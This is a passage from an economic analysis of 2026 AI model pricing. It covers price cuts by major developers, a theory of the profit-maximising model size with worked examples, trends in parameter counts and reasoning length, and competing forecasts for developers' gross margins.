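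The rest of an 80 percent cut has to come out of OpenAI's gross profit, or from savings that it may have found but didn't describe. With a 30 percent saving alone, Luna would still make a gross profit at the new price only if its gross margin at launch was above 71 percent. If serving a million input tokens cost 20 cents at launch and 14 cents afterwards, the gross profit on those tokens would drop from 80 cents to 6 cents, and OpenAI would have to sell about 13 times as many to earn as much as before. 张 warned in August that the cuts might reduce OpenAI's gross margin, and that nobody yet knew whether usage would grow enough to make up for them.

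Competition probably explains much of the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) points out that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task.

Anthropic cut prices too. In June it launched Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10, a third less than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) says that its new small model costs about 75 percent less to run than the old one, and that the company was halving the price of cached text for Sonnet 5.5. By early October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic, and that both companies needed to convince investors that their businesses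 could last.

The steepest cuts were on small models. OpenAI kept Sol's price the same, and Google scheduled its introductory rates for Gemini 4 Argon to rise to $4 and $20 on December 1.

### The model size that earns the most

A developer could respond to cheaper computing by training a larger model and charging more for it. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, a paper from May, work out when that pays. They assume one developer with no competitors, which has to lower its price to sell more tokens:

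price per token = w × f(q) − d × t

Here q is the model's quality and t is the number of tokens sold. The function f(q) converts quality into what customers will pay, w sets the scale, and d is how much the price has to drop for each additional token sold. Multiplying by t gives the revenue:

revenue = w × t × f(q) − d × t²

The costs depend on the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens D, and the number of operations E that a dollar buys. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token, and serving takes two for each token sold:

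training cost = 6nD ÷ E

serving cost = 2nt ÷ E

Selling one more token adds w × f(q) − 2dt to revenue and 2n ÷ E to cost. Profit is highest when the two are equal, which gives the best number of tokens to sell:

t = (w × f(q) − 2n ÷ E) ÷ 2d

Training cost doesn't appear in this formula because it doesn't depend on how many tokens the developer sells. Substituting the best t into the price formula gives the developer's best price, which is halfway between its serving cost and w × f(q), the most any customer would pay.

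Suppose the highest price a developer can charge is $10 per million tokens, serving them costs $2, and the cost of computing then halves. The developer can keep the same model or train one twice as large, which in this example raises the highest price to $12.

| | Highest price | Serving cost | Price charged | Gross margin | Gross profit (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 | $2 | $6.00 | 67% | 100 |
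| Computing twice as cheap, same model | $10 | $1 | $5.50 | 82% | 127 |
| Computing twice as cheap, model twice as large | $12 | $2 | $7.00 | 71% | 156 |

The larger model earns more gross profit at a lower margin, so a developer that maximises profit may accept a margin below the highest possible. Ignoring training costs, the larger model is the better choice if it raises the highest price the developer can charge by more than the $1 it adds to the serving cost.

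Training costs make the larger model less attractive. Hao and Merrill assume that quality depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or training data:

q = the smaller of a × n^α and b × D^β

The exponents are both around 0.3, and a and b measure how efficiently training uses parameters and data. Doubling only the parameters or only the data gains nothing, so a developer has to double both, which quadruples the arithmetic. If the price of computing halves, training the larger model costs twice the original training bill, while retraining the same model costs half. In the example, the larger model pays off only if the original training bill was less than about a fifth of the original gross profit.

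The growth in the best model size depends on how quickly customers lose interest in extra quality. If what they will pay grows with the logarithm of quality, the best size grows at most in proportion to E. When size does grow in proportion to E, n ÷ E and the serving cost per token stay constant, so the developer spends the whole saving on a larger model. If what customers will pay rises linearly with quality, the best size can grow faster than E.

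If the developer runs out of training data, however, the amount of data determines the best model size. Cheaper computing no longer affects that size, but it still lowers serving costs. Half of each saving goes to customers through lower prices, and the other half adds to the developer's profit per token.

### Does the theory fit what developers do?

Hao and Merrill compared their limits with Epoch AI's published growth rates, in which training compute grows fivefold a year, operations per dollar 1.37-fold, and the efficiency of training methods threefold. In the logarithmic case, the most profitable training budget grows at most 4.1-fold a year. They concluded that developers are increasing training faster than this case justifies, but within the 7.6-fold limit of the straight-line case.

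But the fivefold figure counts operations, while the limits are for dollars. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations every year, five times the operations cost only about 3.65 times as much. That is below the lower limit of 4.1, so the comparison doesn't show overspending in either case. Their other warning still holds, because if hardware stopped improving, the limits would drop to 3 and 4.7, and fivefold growth would exceed both.

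The assumption that matters most for margins is that the developer has no competitors. If a rival sold equally good tokens, competition would push the price from the midpoint down close to the serving cost. A developer with a large enough lead in quality can charge more, but only until competitors catch up. Hao and Merrill say that adding competition could change their results.

The theory also covers only one model, while real developers sell several sizes and can use a small model to compete with cheap rivals without cutting the price of the largest. It counts only arithmetic as a serving cost, although memory and idle GPUs often cost more. It leaves out how long a model sells. If customers move on after six months, the developer has fewer token sales to cover the cost of training, so the best model size is smaller than the theory suggests.

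### Have models grown?

Measured by total parameters, the leading open-weight models have grown enormously.

| Model | Year | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion |

That is a 40-fold increase in three years. But DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, so their totals overstate the computation needed for each token. Computation per token fell more than tenfold between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2, while the memory needed to hold the model more than doubled.

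Leading closed models may have shrunk for a while. Outside analysts put the original GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in 2023 and GPT-4o at a few hundred billion a year later, but OpenAI has confirmed neither figure. The fall in OpenAI's prices is consistent with those estimates, since *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) cites evidence that token prices rise roughly in line with parameter count for models that use all their parameters. But prices are a poor guide to a closed model's size because they also include the developer's margin.

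Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that in recent years better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the growth in what models can do.

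Kaplan's figure is for training compute, but the training formula gives a rough idea of the model size it allows. With 50 trillion training tokens, 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model that uses about 330 billion parameters per token. Any compute used for later stages of training would reduce that number. A mixture-of-experts model could still have several trillion parameters in total.

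Hao and Merrill's theory can explain how a developer could grow quickly without training much larger models. In most versions of the theory, methods that get more quality from each parameter reduce the best model size, while methods that get more from each training token increase it. If recent algorithmic progress has mostly improved quality per parameter, developers would have a reason to limit model size even as computing gets cheaper.

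### Spending the savings on longer reasoning

Developers can also get better answers by letting a model of the same size write more. The cost of an answer is roughly proportional to parameters per token times tokens written, so adding 2,700 reasoning tokens to a 300-token reply costs about as much in decode as writing the original reply with a model ten times the size. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found, across 151 benchmark runs, that reasoning models can generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary ones on the same test. The extra tokens were better value on problems that need several steps of inference than on questions that mostly test recall or tests where ordinary models already did well.

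Longer reasoning differs from a larger model mainly in when the developer pays for it. The developer pays to train a larger model before earning anything from it, while most of the cost of longer reasoning comes with each request. The cost of longer reasoning lowers the developer's margin mainly on flat subscriptions.

Reasoning can also get shorter as models improve, as it did on FrontierMath. Developers therefore seem to lengthen reasoning to reach a new level of ability and shorten it afterward.

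### Will margins rise or fall?

The optimistic forecast is that serving costs will keep falling while scarce computing power stops rivals from undercutting the leaders. The first half of 2026 fits this forecast well. Zhu's index shows no fall in the price of a given ability from January to July, and H100s available to rent without a contract were sold out for much of the spring. Anthropic's gross margin in the first half was about 85 percent, up from about 12 percent a year earlier. With prices flat, the developer could keep most of the efficiency gains from better software.

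The pessimistic forecast, that competitors will force developers to pass on their savings, fits the second half of the year better. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices between July and October, GPU rents fell in November, and cheap open-weight models remained available to anyone with the hardware. OpenAI's gross margin had already dropped from 42 percent for all of 2025 to 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to 张, though it was higher than in the first quarter of 2025.

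So far, price cuts and discounts seem to have hurt Anthropic's margin only a little, since they explain little of its third-quarter drop. But Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 came out too late to affect that quarter much.

The two forecasts differ on several figures that companies or researchers already publish:

| Figure | If margins rise | If competition lowers them | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of large models | Holds while serving costs fall | Falls at least as fast as serving costs | Sol unchanged, Opus 5.5 down 20% |
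| Anthropic's gross margin | Stays near 85% or rises | Drops well below 85% | About 85% in the first half of 2026 |
| GPU rents | Stay high, so rivals can't easily expand | Fall, so rivals can add capacity | Falling since November |
| Discount on open-weight models | Stays large, because customers still pay extra for closed ones | Shrinks as closed models get cheaper | 81% |
| Revenue from models under six months old | Stays high, at prices no lower than before | Stays high only because new models are cheaper, or falls | Over 80% |

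GPU rents are the most ambiguous item in the table because lower rents cut a developer's own costs if its contracts are short, but also help its competitors. Anthropic's long contracts would keep much of its computing at the old rates, so a long fall in rents would mostly let rivals with newer, cheaper contracts charge less.

Margins will probably depend more on the price of the largest models than on the price of the small ones. A cut like Luna's might cost a developer little if small models bring in a small share of its revenue. The same cut on Sol or Fable would be much harder to absorb, because even a developer with an 85 percent margin would lose money on every token after an 86 percent price cut, unless its costs also fell.
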